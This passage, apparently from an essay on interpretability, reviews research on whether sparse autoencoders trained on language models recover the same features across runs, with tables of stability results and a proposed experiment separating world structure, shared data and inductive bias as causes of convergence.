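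If a network has one correct set of features, two autoencoders trained on it should find the same set. This test is about as favorable to convergence as possible, because both autoencoders are trained on the same network and data.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired up the features of two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The autoencoders shared 42% of their features when trained on a small language model, but only 30% when trained on Llama 3 8B with 131,000 features each. Many of the unshared features still had clear interpretations, so a feature that is easy to explain isn't necessarily one that another learner would find.

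Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an early language model. They called a feature stable if a similar one appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. The results depended on how the autoencoder enforced sparsity:

| How the autoencoder limits active features | Average active | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
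|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total activity | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| Keeps only the 64 largest | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| Learned threshold for each feature | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features made the reconstruction much worse than removing four times as many unstable ones. Longer training didn't eliminate the unstable features, which leveled off at about 8%.

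Together, the unstable features from one run covered much the same space of directions as those from another, so they weren't simply noise. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Different runs found the other 80 almost perfectly. They also found the plane, but divided it into features differently each time. Learners can therefore find the same space but different variables within it, just as different sets of hidden variables can produce the same low-rank component in a covariance matrix.

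### Blue squares and the size of the list

Two autoencoders can also find different variables because one has room for more features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network that represents three colors and three shapes. An autoencoder with room for six features can learn one for each color and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two features. An autoencoder with room for nine can learn one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. A preference for sparsity favors the second description, even though it hides the fact that color and shape vary independently.

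Something similar seems to happen in real networks. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the features of a large one and found that many of those features were combinations of others. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. Larger autoencoders also captured information that smaller ones had missed entirely. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the autoencoder size that suits the task.

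### Why a sparse result isn't evidence of sparsity

An autoencoder that keeps only the 64 largest features will describe every state with at most 64 features, whether or not the network has any sparse structure. Economists found the same problem with the lasso. A sparse description can also be accurate even when the data has no sparse structure. For example, suppose points are spread evenly in all directions on a flat surface, so that no direction is special. With a list of 360 directions, one degree apart, we can still describe any point using a single direction, with an error below 1% of its distance from the center.

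In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, particularly with larger models, the features were about as easy to explain as those from trained models, and the reconstructions were about as accurate. Heap and colleagues suggest that the text is already sparse, since most words are rare, and that a random network preserves or increases this sparsity. When they gave every word a new random code each time it appeared, the explanations did no better than chance.

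However, the random networks' features mostly responded to one or a few specific words, while features from later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of words.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model as it was and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, while fully trained ones scored 0.90. On a test of editing specific facts, they scored 0.73 and 0.72 respectively. In one version, each feature had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. That still allows a feature that starts out unrelated to a concept to turn until its similarity to the concept is about 0.6. But other versions completely fixed either the directions or the patterns that activate them.

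These failures don't show that networks lack sparse features. Korznikov and colleagues also created data from 3,200 known sparse features, some common and some rare. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of these features, while explaining 71% of the variance. Optimizing for sparsity can therefore give a sparse description of data that has no sparse structure, and it can also miss the right variables when they exist.

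Agreement between runs is a better test, because limiting the number of active features doesn't by itself make two runs produce the same ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable features collapsed when they replaced the trained GPT-2 with one with random weights, although the features could still score highly for interpretability. Training had therefore given the network structure that different autoencoders could find, but this result doesn't show whether that structure came from the world.

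### Three reasons learners might agree

Learners might agree because the world has a structure that any good learner would find, or because people chose the data they learn from. For example, photographers center objects, and caption writers mention things their language has words for. Koepke and colleagues say we should expect vision and language models to agree about broad categories simply because their internet data overlap. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus about what networks converge to. It adds that a representation depends on both the network and the inputs used to test it.

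A third possibility is that learners share an *inductive bias*, a tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit equally well. Shi and colleagues prove that in a simple linear autoencoder, the training procedure determines whether separate runs agree about distances. In another simple model, two training objectives produce distances that differ in size but have the same order. These results show that agreement can depend on how learners are trained, but both hold only under restrictive assumptions, and several of their predictions failed in trained networks outside those assumptions.

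To tell these explanations apart, we have to vary one thing at a time:

| What we change | If the world explains agreement | If shared data explains it | If shared bias explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each learner gets its own data, which machines collect without human selection or captions | Agreement stays | Agreement falls | Agreement stays |
| Learners get the same data but have different designs and training methods | Agreement stays | Agreement stays | Agreement falls |
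| Learners keep the same design but study a simulated world with a different structure | Variables change | Variables change | Variables stay much the same |

Most existing comparisons of learners vary several factors at once. A vision model and a language model differ in design, training and type of input, so any of these could explain why they disagree about fine distinctions. Their agreement about broad categories is also hard to interpret, because people selected both the images and the text. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the measured similarity may reflect spurious correlations, and recommends studying how systems use their representations in tasks.

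A machine like the light tunnel, whose inputs the experimenters know, would allow a cleaner test. We could give one learner the camera images and another the light sensor readings, train them in different ways, and check whether each develops separate variables for the lamp's red, green and blue levels. We could then replace the three color settings with one control for overall brightness and two for the balance between colors. If the world alone determines the variables, learners trained on the new controls should still find red, green and blue. Finding brightness and balance instead would mean that the variables depend on what the experimenter can change.
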